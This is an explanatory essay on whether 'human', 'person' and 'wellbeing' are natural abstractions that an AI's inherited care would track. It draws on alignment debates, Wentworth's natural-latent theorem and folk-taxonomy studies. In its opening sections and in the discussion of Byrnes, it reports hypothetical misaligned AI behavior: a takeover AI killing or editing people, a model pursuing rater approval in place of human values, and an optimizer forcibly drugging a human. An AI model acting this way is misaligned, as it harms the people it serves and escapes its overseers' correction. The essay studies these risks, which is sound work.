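# Is "human" a natural concept that an AI's care would track?

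## The hope that an AI's care for humans would reach real people

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Much of it deals with failure, in particular with a system far more capable than people that takes control of the world's resources to pursue some other goal. Some researchers expect an indifferent system to use up the sunlight, land and matter that people need to live, killing everyone as a side effect. Others think the system might well leave people alive, because it might have picked up a little concern for humans from human writing and from training that rewarded good behavior toward people. Concern acquired this way is *inherited care*.

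An AI's inherited care for humans could be too weak, or it could have the wrong object. The AI might care about "humans" as it understands the word, but its concept might exclude people now alive or include things nobody else would call human. One answer is that "human", "person" and "wellbeing" are natural abstractions, meaning concepts that any capable learner comes to share. If so, an AI that cared about humans would care about the beings people mean by the word.

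### How little care would be enough

In 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the case that an AI might care about humans a small amount, in an online exchange with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano thought an AI takeover would have roughly a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but he disputed the claim that an AI would care so little about humans either way that it would use them for their atoms.

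Christiano measured kindness by the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping weak agents get what they want. He estimated that humans would collectively spend much more than one millionth of their resources on whatever weak agents happen to exist. He thought Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky seemed to put about 90% probability on an AI spending less than one trillionth. By these figures, humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, are at least a million times kinder than the level Soares and Yudkowsky predicted for AI. Christiano asked what justified such confidence in the gap.

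Christiano's own reasons for expecting some kindness were loose. Minds like ours have many half-consistent preferences, and the more they have, the more likely it is that a few are kind. There is almost no selection pressure against an amount of kindness as small as a trillionth. Developers also train AI systems to behave kindly and to imitate humans, many of whom are kind. A critic could answer that every species mistakes its own quirks for universal ones, as humans would if they expected aliens to like ice cream. Christiano replied that any species building a powerful AI would ask whether it will be kind, so humans did not pick the question because of how they happened to turn out. He granted that a system would eventually lose its kindness if developers trained it for long enough on cases where kindness was a serious liability.

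Christiano also used cows to explain the kind of care he meant. Someone who only liked how cows look could be better satisfied by highly optimized cow-shaped objects. He argued that people care a little about actual cows and about them getting what they want, even though people kill cows when it serves some other purpose.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, later estimated that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and take well below one billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Greenblatt thought it perhaps 85% likely that an AI in control would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive. That figure includes motivation from deals with other powerful beings who want humans to survive, as well as inherited care. One reader objected that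 a slight preference for something does not guarantee it a share of the resources, since a shopper who values peaches at five dollars and apples at five cents just buys peaches. Greenblatt answered that the estimate concerned a willingness to make small sacrifices in the decisions that actually come up, which is stronger than a slight preference.

### Care with the wrong object

Soares accepted much of this. He wrote that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents in precisely the right way, the people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he objected that the phrase "caring about the preferences of weak agents" leaves open what counts as an agent, which of its preferences matter and what it takes to satisfy them. An AI might grant people's wishes exactly as stated, in which case only the most careful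 people would come through alive and well. It might also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes letting the baby grow up. A clever enough AI could work out which interpretation humans would endorse on reflection, but Soares argued that an AI with a different interpretation would have no reason to switch.

Christiano thought this made kindness sound more delicate than it is. He argued that ordinary people who see that some creature hates their help will try something else, and that a rough respect for autonomy is enough to rule out killing everyone. Soares worried less about help that the recipients hate than about a series of steps that they endorse one by one but that leads somewhere they would never have agreed to go at the start. By the end he had shifted a little, giving at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that an AI would keep existing humans around but warp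 them in some direction it prefers. He suggested that they disagreed because Christiano seemed to regard the human way of caring about others as especially "simple" or "natural". Soares could believe that about granting every wish within a budget, but he found it hard to believe about doing right by someone in an intuitively reasonable way.

Yudkowsky and Soares give more cases in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI that likes having humans around might edit them to suit its other tastes, much as a nature lover might remove the more agonizing parasites. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might save space by digitizing everyone's brain and leaving the copies alone in a simulation, where whoever first masters the environment becomes permanent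 dictator. Or it might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these cases as illustrations and expect that a real AI would not care in any of these ways. The cases do show that knowing an AI "cares a little" tells us very little about what would happen to people. They cannot show how likely the bad readings are compared with the ordinary one, and a system that has read most of what people have written about people is well placed to know that people do not mean nematodes. Greenblatt's estimates already account for part of the problem, because they count as dead anyone whom an AI uploads against their considered wishes or edits into a very different person.

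### The argument in three steps

A natural abstraction is a summary of some part of the world that many different learners come to use, because it keeps the information that helps predict things far away and drops the rest. A wheel is the standard everyday example, used in AISafety.info's *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis?* An exact description of a wheel's atoms would take more than 10^26 numbers. But an observer who knows its shape, its rotation and a few other quantities can predict nearly everything about how it will affect a car or a road, so any mind that deals with wheels has reason to track those quantities and ignore the other details. John Wentworth, the alignment researcher most closely associated with the idea, has since worked on a formal version based on "natural latents".

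Applied to inherited care, the argument needs three things to be true:

1. Capable learners converge on the concept, so that an AI's "human" picks out what people's "human" picks out.
2. The AI's inherited care attaches to that concept and not to something that merely resembles it.
3. The attachment survives as the AI becomes more capable.

Wentworth argued in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) that if natural abstraction fails badly, an AI that aims to keep humans around would keep its own alien version of "humans" and replace the real ones with something that uses fewer resources. If natural abstraction holds, most human concepts carry over into the categories the AI uses to describe the world, and methods that depend on shared concepts become possible again. Wentworth gave Yudkowsky's pessimism on this point a 10–20% chance of being basically right.

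Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he expected an AI's concepts to match human ones fairly well where they serve only to predict the natural world. He would not be surprised, for example, to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected a worse match for concepts tied to action, and the worst for concepts whose boundaries depend on the workings of the mind that holds them, a group in which he included human values. He guessed that the larger disagreement was over whether machine learning can reliably point an AI at any chosen goal, even when the AI has the right concept. Wentworth answered that he did not expect ordinary training to do this either.

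Knowing a concept is different from caring about what it names. A network that learns to predict text has to model people, because people wrote the text and most of it is about them. Predicting more accurately what hurts or pleases someone lowers the network's error, however it later uses that knowledge. A fraudster who preys on pensioners needs to understand very well what they fear and hope for, but uses that understanding to harm them. Evidence that an AI has an accurate concept of human welfare is therefore evidence only that its concept has converged with ours, not that the AI cares about it.

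Wentworth's earlier essay *Alignment By Default* (2020) discusses how an AI that knows what people value might come to care about it. His answer depends on the idea of a proxy, which is something that correlates with the intended object in familiar conditions but is not that object. For example, a queue outside a restaurant is a proxy for good food, but it stops being a reliable one if the owner pays people to stand in it. Developers cannot train an AI on human values directly, so they train it on a proxy such as people's ratings of its behavior. In the hopeful case, the network has already formed a compact concept of what people value while learning to predict. Using that concept is then the easiest way to get high ratings, and the AI ends up pursuing the values themselves. In the pessimistic case, the AI learns how the raters behave, including their mistakes, and pursues high ratings.

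The hopeful story requires data that is good enough to point at the concept but too noisy to reveal the raters' habits. Wentworth, who did the most to promote natural abstractions, warned that no such middle range may exist. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would form a simple representation of human values and, given that, only a 10–20% chance that training would make a system care about it. He put the chance of the whole path working at roughly 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long run. On his estimates, the main obstacle is getting a system that has the concept to care about it.

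Training can produce caring behavior that extends beyond its original subject. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained language models on a small set of synthetic documents meant to make them reason more compassionately about animals. The resulting model scored 77% on a benchmark of animal-welfare reasoning, against 40% for a comparable model trained on instruction-style examples. It also showed more concern for humans, and the effect held up better under further training. This is encouraging for inherited care, but such a benchmark scores what a model writes, so a model that had learned to write as a compassionate character would do equally well.

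That reservation matters most for the claim that the attachment lasts. *Does Claude care about others the same way humans do?*, an essay about Anthropic's AI model, argues that developers train such a system to predict what a caring character would write and then reinforce the performance. It predicts that behavior will diverge sharply once the system has far more capability and options, and notes that nobody can safely test some of the situations that matter, such as a real chance to take over the world. Steven Byrnes gives a mechanism in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). He argues that today's language models get their abilities almost entirely by imitating humans, who are mostly not ruthless, whereas a system that searches for whatever actions best achieve an objective will turn "it's good if the human is happy" into a plan to drug the human by force. One commenter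 pointed out that a growing share of language model training is trial and error toward objectives, which makes the two kinds of system harder to distinguish.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had raised a related doubt in the 2023 exchange. He found it plausible that an AI of roughly human ability could share a concept of kindness toward existing beings, but he did not expect the concept to hold together under long reflection or under extreme optimization, a search for the highest-scoring outcome however strange. His example was that people once cared about the gods in the sky, and did not feel they had abandoned any of their values when they dropped the concept. Another participant answered that an AI with even a little kindness would refuse to change itself if it could foresee that the result would horrify it. Habryka replied that the result would horrify humans but seem perfectly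 fine to the AI.

### Human, person, wellbeing

People who hope that an AI will "care about us" rarely say which of three things they want it to care about, and the three are not the same type of concept.

"Human" in its plainest sense means a member of a biological species. Of the three senses, this is the best candidate for a *natural kind*, a grouping that exists in the world whether or not anyone has a use for it. Gold is an example, since atoms with 79 protons formed a group long before anyone mined them. A natural abstraction need not be a natural kind. "Wheel" is a good natural abstraction, but wheels exist only because people had a use for them. An AI could care about humans in the biological sense and still treat them badly. Greenblatt mentions an AI that boils the oceans while keeping people alive in a shelter, and the edited humans on Yudkowsky and Soares's list might still belong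 to the species.

"Person" means someone who counts, with a life of their own and claims on others. It looks more like a *cluster concept*, which people apply using several criteria, none strictly required, that they can weigh differently. A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post gave marriage as an example. After a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest may hold that two people were never married and a neighbor that they obviously were, and neither has misunderstood the word. The nematode paradise comes from defining "person" absurdly broadly. The digitized brains are harder to classify, because people who agree on every physical fact about an upload can disagree about whether the person is still there.

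"Wellbeing" is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The danger is mostly that an AI would care about a proxy for wellbeing instead. Granted wishes, reported happiness and a pleasant brain state ordinarily accompany a good life, but the forcibly drugged human in Byrnes's example has a pleasant brain state without a good life.

An AI could get all three concepts right and still fail the people now alive, for the reason Christiano gave in his cow example. Anyone who cares about a category can act on that care by creating better members of it, and an AI that wanted as much human wellbeing as possible might do best by replacing the present population with people who are easier to please. Christiano meant kindness toward agents that already exist, because they exist. That requires an AI to care about particular individuals, and a shared concept of "human" only helps it find them.

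## Wentworth's argument that "human" is a concept like "tree"

The argument that "human" is a natural abstraction comes from *Alignment By Default*, where Wentworth started with a model that has no concepts in it. A computer simulation that tracks every molecule in a forest would be such a model. It could predict anything anyone might observe there, so in one sense it would contain everything there is to know about trees, but nothing in it would mark which molecules belong to a tree. Someone who wanted to use the simulation to protect trees would first need a rule for picking out those molecules, and that rule would be long and hard to find. Wentworth called this rule the *embedding* of trees in the model.

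A molecule-by-molecule simulation of people would contain human values in the same sense. It would hold all the information about those values, because it has to predict what people do, but no part of it would represent them. Wentworth concluded that predictive power alone does not give a model a usable concept, and that the hard part is pointing to the thing one means.

### Why networks find trees

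Trained neural networks do better than the simulation. Developers train them only to predict, yet some have a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees. Wentworth noted that this happens across a range of network designs and training datasets, so he looked for the cause in the trees themselves.

Wentworth's explanation depends on noise. The exact positions of a tree's molecules, or the pattern on its bark, have some effect on a distant observer, but the random motion of the air in between swamps it, so only a short summary of the tree gets through. A molecule-level simulation doesn't need the summary because it tracks every detail. A real network has limited capacity, so it does better to keep the summary and drop the rest. Different networks should arrive at similar summaries, because what survives the noise depends on the forest rather than on the network.

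In a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he added an argument from how babies learn words. By his count, a learner with no prior idea of which groupings are plausible would need about two to the power of a million examples to work out which one-megabyte images show an apple. A baby needs one or two, so it must have narrowed down the possible groupings before hearing the word. This is good evidence that people share concepts before they learn language, but since all babies have human brains, it doesn't show whether apples stand out because of how the world is or because of how human brains are.

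One reviewer of *Alignment By Default* thought a learned pattern reflects both the world and the learner's built-in expectations, for example that patterns recur, occupy one region of space and time, and consist of smaller patterns close together. Brains have these expectations, and image-recognition networks have them to a lesser extent. The reviewer thought future systems would probably have them too, because they are so useful. The reviewer's example of an unnatural concept was "head or thumb but not any other body part", which anyone can understand but nobody would think of when trying to make sense of a picture. That makes naturalness a matter of degree, with "tree" near one end and "head or thumb" near the other.

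### From "tree" to "human"

Wentworth then applied the same reasoning to people. "Human" summarizes whatever about one human is relevant to humans far away, as "tree" does for trees. A doctor who has examined a few people in Oslo knows a great deal about a stranger in Lima, including how many lungs the stranger has and roughly how long they can go without water. But knowing where one patient has freckles doesn't help the doctor predict where the stranger has them.

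Human values look like a harder case. Evolution put them together from rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce, and nothing about the result seems natural. Wentworth answered that trees are just as messy inside, yet "tree" is a natural abstraction. He compared values to a tree's branching pattern, which is a property of the tree, rather than to the tree itself. If the concept "human" divides roughly into parts, he expected values to be one of them.

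Wentworth's 70% estimate for a simple embedding of human values depends on this step, and his biggest doubt was about how to think of such properties. The comparison with branching is weak in one respect, because anyone can see how a tree branches, but an observer has to infer what people value from behavior that often goes against those values.

### What people value, and their values

Wentworth later wrote that nearly everyone he talked to about the essay had missed the distinction between human values and their inputs, which are the things people care about. He was confident that the inputs, such as trees, cars and other humans, are natural abstractions. People do not care about quantum fields or random collections of atoms. He was much less confident that "human values" are themselves a natural abstraction, because values vary across cultures far more than opinions about what is a tree.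 He repeated the correction in a 2022 discussion of Soares's essay *Niceness is unnatural*, and called himself agnostic about values. He has also said that his 70% was for the inputs, and that he would now give them at least 85%.

The essay attached the 70% to "human values", so the correction matters to the argument. "Other humans" is on Wentworth's list of inputs, so the case for a shared concept of "human" still holds. But an AI that knows which objects are humans also needs to know what is good for them, and the corrected argument gives much less reason to expect it to share our view of that.

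The reviewer who came up with "head or thumb" distinguished two possible meanings of "human values". One is whatever an ideal philosopher would settle on after very long reflection. The reviewer could not have recognized ten examples of that, which is evidence against its being a natural abstraction. The other is what people mean when they use the phrase. Any system that learns from human language will pick this up, whether or not natural abstractions exist, but ordinary usage is full of contradictions. The reviewer did not want to live with an AI that maximized "human values" in the average YouTube video's sense, and expected it to produce a lot of showy virtue and little improvement in the world.

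### Two conditions on a shared concept

The 2020 essay gave no precise test for a natural abstraction. Wentworth and Lorell supplied one in *Natural Latents* (2025). They started from the problem, made famous by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two models can make exactly the same predictions about the world and have completely different internal structures. They asked when one agent can nevertheless be sure that its concept is recoverable from another agent's concepts, whatever those are.

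The two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and agree on the probability of every combination of observations. Each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a hidden variable, or *latent*, written Λ. A *natural latent* must meet two conditions.

*Mediation* means that Λ accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Once an agent knows Λ, learning X₁ gives no further help in predicting X₂:

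P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] × P[X₂ | Λ]

*Redundancy* means that an agent can work out Λ from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Real cases meet these conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. For redundancy, the error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing just one of the two observations.

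The temperature of a gas in a sealed container nearly meets both conditions. Any small region of the gas gives almost the same reading, so temperature is redundant. Once an observer knows the temperature, they can learn practically nothing about the motion of the molecules in one corner from the motion in the opposite corner, so temperature also mediates.

Each condition is easy to meet on its own. Mediation requires a latent to hold enough information. A complete record of X₁ does this trivially, since nothing about X₁ remains to be learned. Redundancy keeps a latent from holding too much information, so a constant, such as the number 7, is trivially redundant.

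The central theorem is that any latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂ determines any latent that is redundant across them. To see why, suppose Bob's latent mediates and he knows its value. For him, X₁ and X₂ are now independent. Alice's redundant latent can be computed from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two results always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so given the value of Bob's latent, Alice's can have only one value.

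If Alice's latent is natural, it is therefore guaranteed to be a function of any mediating latent Bob might use. Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so the guarantee requires that Alice's latent be recoverable from either one alone, which is the redundancy condition. So among mediating latents, only the natural ones come with the guarantee. If both agents use natural latents, each can fully translate the other's.

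### The coin example

Wentworth and Lorell gave a numerical example of the theorem. Carol has a coin of unknown bias, and she regards every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority side is approximately redundant, because Carol will usually get the same majority both times. The two majorities are likely to differ only if the coin is nearly fair.

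Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side of the first. A rough check gives about the same figure. From a thousand flips, one can estimate the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so the majority is in doubt only for coins within 0.03 of fair. About 6% of the possible biases fall in that range, and each leaves about one bit of uncertainty, so the average over all coins is about 0.06 bits.

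The theorem limits the total error to the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here that is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Someone who knows the coin's bias therefore knows almost for certain which side had the majority.

The reverse is not true, because a person who knows only that heads had the majority cannot tell whether the coin lands heads 60% or 90% of the time. The majority side is redundant but does not mediate, so it is not a natural latent. The bias is much closer to being one, since either batch gives a good estimate of it and it accounts for everything the batches share.

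### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is about what someone could compute from Bob's latent, and Bob may never compute it. If his latent is the complete record of X₁, he meets every condition of the theorem, but he is like the forest simulation, which contains trees without pointing to them. The 2020 argument needs Bob to use the concept as a unit. Wentworth and Lorell give an intuitive reason to expect this, but do not prove it. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a system with limited capacity between its observations and its predictions saves room by passing on only that variable.

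In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth calls natural latents a major foothold and arguably the only rigorous one so far. He writes that the theory covers which information a system needs to pass around, but covers much less of how the system would represent it. By 2025 he was working mainly on finding the next foothold.

A natural latent may also not exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ have some feature on which they always agree, and are unrelated apart from it. Many pairs of things overlap more loosely, with no single feature that can be determined from either one alone and explains the whole overlap. For such pairs, Alice can have a good concept with no guarantee that Bob's concepts contain it.

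### A genome in every cell, a life in single days

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate their conditions with gases, coins and dice. The same conditions can serve as a rough test of "human" and "wellbeing", though the two illustrations below are not theirs.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are a skin cell and a liver cell from the same person. Nearly every cell with a nucleus carries the person's whole genome, so a laboratory can test either cell for a human genome and get the same answer. Redundancy therefore holds almost perfectly. But having a human genome does not mediate between the two cells, because they share more than their species, including the millions of small genetic variants that distinguish this person from a neighbor. The person's full genome mediates much better, though still imperfectly, because the body's condition, such as its age or a fever, also affects both cells.

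"Has a human genome" is thus like the majority side of Carol's coin. It is redundant, and any latent that accounts for what the two cells share will determine it. An agent that understood the cells well enough to predict one from the other would have this information, even if it had never heard the word "human".

When we compare two cells, the individual's genome is the latent that comes closest to natural, and it picks out one person (or a pair of identical twins). To get the species, we can compare two strangers. We can learn the general human body plan by examining either one. Once we know that plan, we learn little about one stranger from the details of the other, unless they share a family or a language. This is close to what Wentworth meant in 2020 by information relevant to faraway humans. Individuals also do well on the test, which is mildly encouraging because care for the people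 now alive has to reach particular people.

The genome in the same cells is also enough to tell that something is a mammal and a primate. Charlie Steiner objects that there are too many natural abstractions in the title of a 2022 post, which is listed in *Natural Abstraction*, LessWrong's index of forum posts on the subject. That could be a problem because an AI might share all of these concepts with us, and its care could still track "primate" rather than "human".

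"Is doing well" performs much worse. Let X₁ and X₂ be two days in someone's life. Suppose half of all people are doing well and have good days 80% of the time, while everyone else has good days 40% of the time. Before seeing either day, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about whether a given person is doing well. After seeing one day, the observer still has about 0.88 bits on average, compared with 0.058 in the coin example. With a redundancy error that large, the limit in the theorem is about 1.75 bits. A yes-or-no question has at most one bit of uncertainty, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case.

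Longer stretches of time help. Wentworth and Lorell recommend the same remedy for a die, where comparing one batch of 500 rolls with another works much better than treating each roll separately. With the made-up numbers above, a hundred days would leave almost no doubt. But that calculation assumes that days are independent once we know whether the person is doing well. Real days are not, because the same job, marriage and bad back affect both Tuesday and Friday, so "is doing well" also fails mediation.

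A latent that did mediate would have to include the person's job, marriage, back and temperament. Two very different agents might well converge on all of that, but they would still have to decide how much the bad back counts against the happy marriage, and nothing they could observe on either day would settle it. Wentworth's correction therefore also applies to a single life, where the inputs look like natural abstractions but the overall judgment of them does not.

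Like Yudkowsky, a commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* expected a poor match between human and AI concepts when those concepts depend on the mind that holds them, and gave "love", "humor" and probably "consciousness" as examples. The commenter also doubted that an AI could extend such concepts to new situations as people would, because how human values develop on reflection also depends on how human minds work.

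### When one agent predicts better

The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, though Wentworth and Lorell allow small errors in mediation and redundancy. An AI far more capable than people would probably predict many things about them better than they can. It might detect the start of a depression from one day's conversation, long before friends or doctors noticed. It and the doctors would then assign different probabilities to what happens in the coming weeks, and the theorem would no longer apply. Even slight disagreement can break the result, as Wentworth has acknowledged and as the title of a June 2024 LessWrong post, "Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures", suggests. He thinks other versions of the theory partly get around this.

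This weakens the argument less than it first appears to, because Alice and Bob need to agree only about the two things in question. When people already predict something nearly as well as anyone could, a more capable agent's predictions can't differ much from theirs. A geneticist who has sequenced one cell can predict almost the entire sequence of another from the same body, and greater intelligence would hardly improve on that. People are much worse at predicting how one another's lives will go, so the agreement condition is most likely to hold for the genome and least likely to hold for wellbeing.

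The case for a shared concept is even stronger for gases, because every collision multiplies any uncertainty about how the molecules are moving. After a short time, only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume help with prediction, and Wentworth points out that this is as true for a superintelligence or an alien as for a human. The argument is weaker for people, because their bodies and brains preserve small details. Someone can remember a chance remark for forty years and change a will because of it. A more capable observer could use such details, so we have less reason to expect its summary of a person to leave out the same details as ours.

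### Phones, wifi and wheels

Before any of this mathematics existed, there was a simpler doubt about whether an AI would separate humans from the things around them at all. It arose from experiments with Overcooked, a video game in which players run a kitchen together. AI agents that learned the game by playing with copies of themselves cooperated very well with each other but badly with people, who had not been part of their training. According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah and Micah Carroll Publish "Collaborating with Humans Requires Understanding Them"* (2019), the researchers concluded that modeling humans is important.

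In the comments on *Human-AI Collaboration*, Shah's forum post about the work, a reader asked whether an AI might do better to skip learning about humans and just adapt to whatever player it met. Shah answered that the wider the range of possible partners, the harder it is to coordinate with them. Two people who each say "heads" or "tails" and want to match can probably do it, but nobody can match with a completely arbitrary agent.

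The reader also objected that an AI that merely adapts to its surroundings has no need to distinguish humans from the complicated objects that accompany them. If it thinks that phones and cars are parts of humans, we should be suspicious of its opinions on how to satisfy human values. Shah replied that by the time AI systems could adapt that well, they would have a good concept of "human", because "human" is a natural category. He expected people to dispute this and chose not to defend it there.

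Natural latents suggest a possible defense. Suppose an AI observes the same woman on two occasions. If she has her phone both times, the AI can infer the phone from either observation as well as it can infer her, so it has no reason to treat the two as separate things. To separate them, it needs observations of her without the phone, such as when she is swimming or after the phone has been stolen. Centuries of writing describe people without phones, so the objection is much stronger against an agent trained in one narrow setting, like the Overcooked players, than against a language model trained on that writing.

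Language models face a different version of it, because they know people mostly through text. A model can predict much of that text equally well by representing an online account that posts opinions and answers messages, or by representing the account's owner. An AI that cared about the account might be satisfied if a program kept posting after the owner died. Human writing also contains many obituaries and hacked accounts, so a capable model is unlikely to confuse the account with its owner. It could still care about the account if caring about what people type was enough to do well in training.

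### What every civilization would know

People who disagree about whether "human" is a natural concept are sometimes answering different questions. One is whether a mind would have the concept without ever encountering humans, and the other is whether it would form the concept after encountering them. A civilization in another galaxy that had never heard of Earth would have a concept of hydrogen but not of Lyon. If it sent a ship to map France, though, the crew would soon want a name for the dense patch of buildings where the Rhône meets the Saône.

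"Human" is a concept like "Lyon" in that a distant civilization would have no reason to think of it, because our bodies and minds are accidents of evolution. For inherited care, concepts only have to converge enough that a learner who encounters humans forms roughly our concept of them. An AI trained on human data has already encountered humans, so the concept's absence in a distant civilization is no objection to inherited care.

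The stronger type of convergence matters for a different hope, that intelligent systems would become kind even if they learned nothing from us. Soares rejected that hope in *Niceness is unnatural*, arguing that there are many ways to do what kindness did for our ancestors without being kind. He may well be right, but inherited care only requires an AI to pick up some kindness from us and direct it at the right beings.

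The ship's crew would draw Lyon's edge where the buildings thin out, well beyond the official city limits. They would have to read French law to find the official line. A language model has read what people write about who counts as "human" or a "person", so it can learn where people draw that line even when nothing else in the world marks it.

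## Bird names in New Guinea and animal groupings among the Itza' Maya

Language models can learn even arbitrary categories from human writing, so comparing peoples who live far apart and have had little contact is a better test of whether a concept is natural. If "tree" and "human" are natural abstractions, these peoples should group living things in much the same way.

The best-known evidence comes from Jared Diamond, who studied the bird names of the Fore, a people of Papua New Guinea. In *Indigenous and Scientific Kinds*, the philosopher David Ludwig cites Diamond's 1966 finding that 85% of 110 Fore bird categories corresponded exactly to a category in scientific taxonomy. Among the Tzeltal Maya of southern Mexico, 61% of basic plant categories matched a scientific species, as did 44% to 92% of animal categories, depending on the method.

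How closely folk categories match scientific species depends on which categories researchers compare. In 1966, Brent Berlin and two colleagues examined 200 of the smallest Tzeltal plant categories and found that only 34% matched a single scientific species, while 41% combined several species and 25% covered only part of one. They concluded that there was no predictable correspondence. By 1973 they had reversed themselves on essentially the same data by changing the unit of comparison, as the anthropologist James Boster recounts in *Categories and Cognitive Anthropology*. For example, "sweet corn" and "popcorn" each cover part of a species, but "corn" matches one exactly.

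There are independent reasons to prefer the level with the best score, so moving to it is less suspicious than it looks. Children learn names like "corn", "oak" and "robin" first, and people usually give these names when asked what a thing is. The anthropologist Scott Atran calls categories at this level *generic species*, because in any one place a genus often has only one species and nobody needs to tell the two ranks apart. *Modular and cultural factors in biological understanding* (Atran 2002) compared the Itza' Maya, who live in the rainforest of northern Guatemala, with college students in rural Michigan. Of 42 basic Itza' names for mammals, 36 referred to a single biological species, as did 30 of 40 Michigan names. About 70% of those species were the only local members of their genus.

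This makes the agreement less impressive than it looks from the percentages. People who live near only one kind of bear can agree with scientists about which animals are bears without having to decide a hard case. Humans are an extreme example, since only one human species is alive anywhere. People may agree about which creatures are human largely because Neanderthals are extinct.

### Sorting animals into piles

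People recognize some groupings they have no names for, so researchers also ask them to sort specimens or pictures. In a successive pile sort, a participant puts items that belong together into piles, then splits the piles into smaller ones and merges them into larger ones. These choices produce a tree, with near-identical kinds on neighboring branches and very different kinds on distant ones.

Average-link clustering combines many people's sorts into one tree. It starts with each animal as its own group and joins the two that participants treated as most alike. It then keeps joining the two closest groups, using the average distance between their members, until a single tree contains every animal. Researchers can then check whether animals that are close on this tree are also close on the scientific one.

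Atran, Medin and Ross (2002), in *Evolution and Devolution of Knowledge*, report such comparisons for mammals, reptiles, birds, trees, palms and freshwater fish. The participants included lowland Maya, Native American Menominee from Wisconsin, and several other groups in the United States. People agreed with science much better on what an oak or a robin is than on which larger groups they belong to. The correlation with scientific taxonomy averaged 0.75 at the level of oak and robin, and about 0.5 with higher levels included. Squaring those figures shows that the folk and scientific taxonomies share a little over half of their variation in the first case and a quarter in the second.

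Many of the mismatches come from how species look or whether they are poisonous. The Itza' put swallows and swifts in one category because they look alike. They group coral snakes with vipers, both of which are poisonous, and they treat two trees with toxic sap as varieties of one kind. But usefulness can't explain the whole system, because the Itza' also name many plants they have no use for, and they group the wild tapir with horses, as zoologists do.

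Bats are the most widespread mismatch. The Itza' class them with birds. According to *Birds*, a chapter in a reference work on the ancestor of the Oceanic languages, words descended from the ancestral term for "bird" almost always also cover bats. Anindilyakwa, spoken on an island off northern Australia, has no word for "bird". Its nearest term covers birds, bats and most insects.

Ludwig denies that these peoples are simply mistaken. Bats and birds share wings, light bones, a fast metabolism and many of the same enemies, and both spread seeds through the forest. Zoologists know this but give priority to ancestry, while the Itza' give more weight to what animals do in the forest. People who live by tending that forest have no obvious reason to put ancestry first.

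Boster tested whether people sort birds as they do because their culture taught them to. He gave museum specimens from the Peruvian Amazon to American undergraduates who had no zoological training and did not know South American birds. The students sorted them much as ornithologists and the local Awajún and Wambis peoples did. The agreement was weaker for songbirds, a large order whose members diverged recently and still look alike. Untrained people seem to recognize sharp divisions between groups of birds and to disagree where the divisions are blurred.

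### The same animals, different conclusions

People who share a category may still draw different conclusions from it. When asked which other species are at risk from a disease that strikes one species, American students tend to pick the most closely related ones. The Itza' often consider where the animals live and how they come into contact. Atran and colleagues note that neither the Itza' nor American experts such as birdwatchers expect a disease to pass between species in different ecological zones. On such tasks, Americans who know a lot about nature respond more like Maya elders without schooling than like American students.

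In *The Native Mind*, Medin and Atran therefore call undergraduates the odd group out, which is a problem for a field that has mostly studied undergraduates. They also acknowledge that their Itza' participants were elders who still spoke a dying language, while the typical Itza' now speaks mainly Spanish. The results show what people can know after a lifetime in the forest, but they are a poor guide to what the average villager knows.

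Two minds can share a category but reason differently about its members, which is a problem for inherited care. An AI and a doctor could agree on exactly which beings are human and still disagree about whether a treatment that helped one of them will help the others.

### Structure in the world or in the observer

There are two main explanations for the agreement, and they make different predictions about a learner that is not human.

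One explanation is that the world is already divided up. Boster asks us to imagine three people comparing a gull, a jay and a cardinal. The first looks at their feet, the second at their beaks and the third at whether they have a crest. All three pick the gull as the odd one out, because the features go together. Ludwig builds his account on a similar idea, that many species are *property clusters*, whose members share many features though no single feature is required. In the version he adopts, from the philosopher Matthew Slater, having some of the features is a reliable sign of having the rest. A villager who cared only about which animals might attack would therefore arrive at the same category of jaguars as a zoologist who studied their genes.

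This closely resembles the redundancy condition on natural latents, because an observer can identify the kind from any of several separate sets of evidence. It predicts that a non-human learner, whatever its senses, would also come to recognize jaguars if it could observe enough of their features.

The other explanation is that people agree because they have the same eyes and brains. Boster and Roy D'Andrade looked for signs of this by taking 16 measurements of the size and color of bird specimens and finding which measurements best accounted for each group's sorting. The Awajún, the Wambis, the students and the scientists all relied on the same features, and switched to a different set for songbirds. So these groups are not fully independent learners, however little contact they have had. A learner that noticed other features would reach the same categories where those features occur together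 with the ones people use, but it might reach different categories elsewhere.

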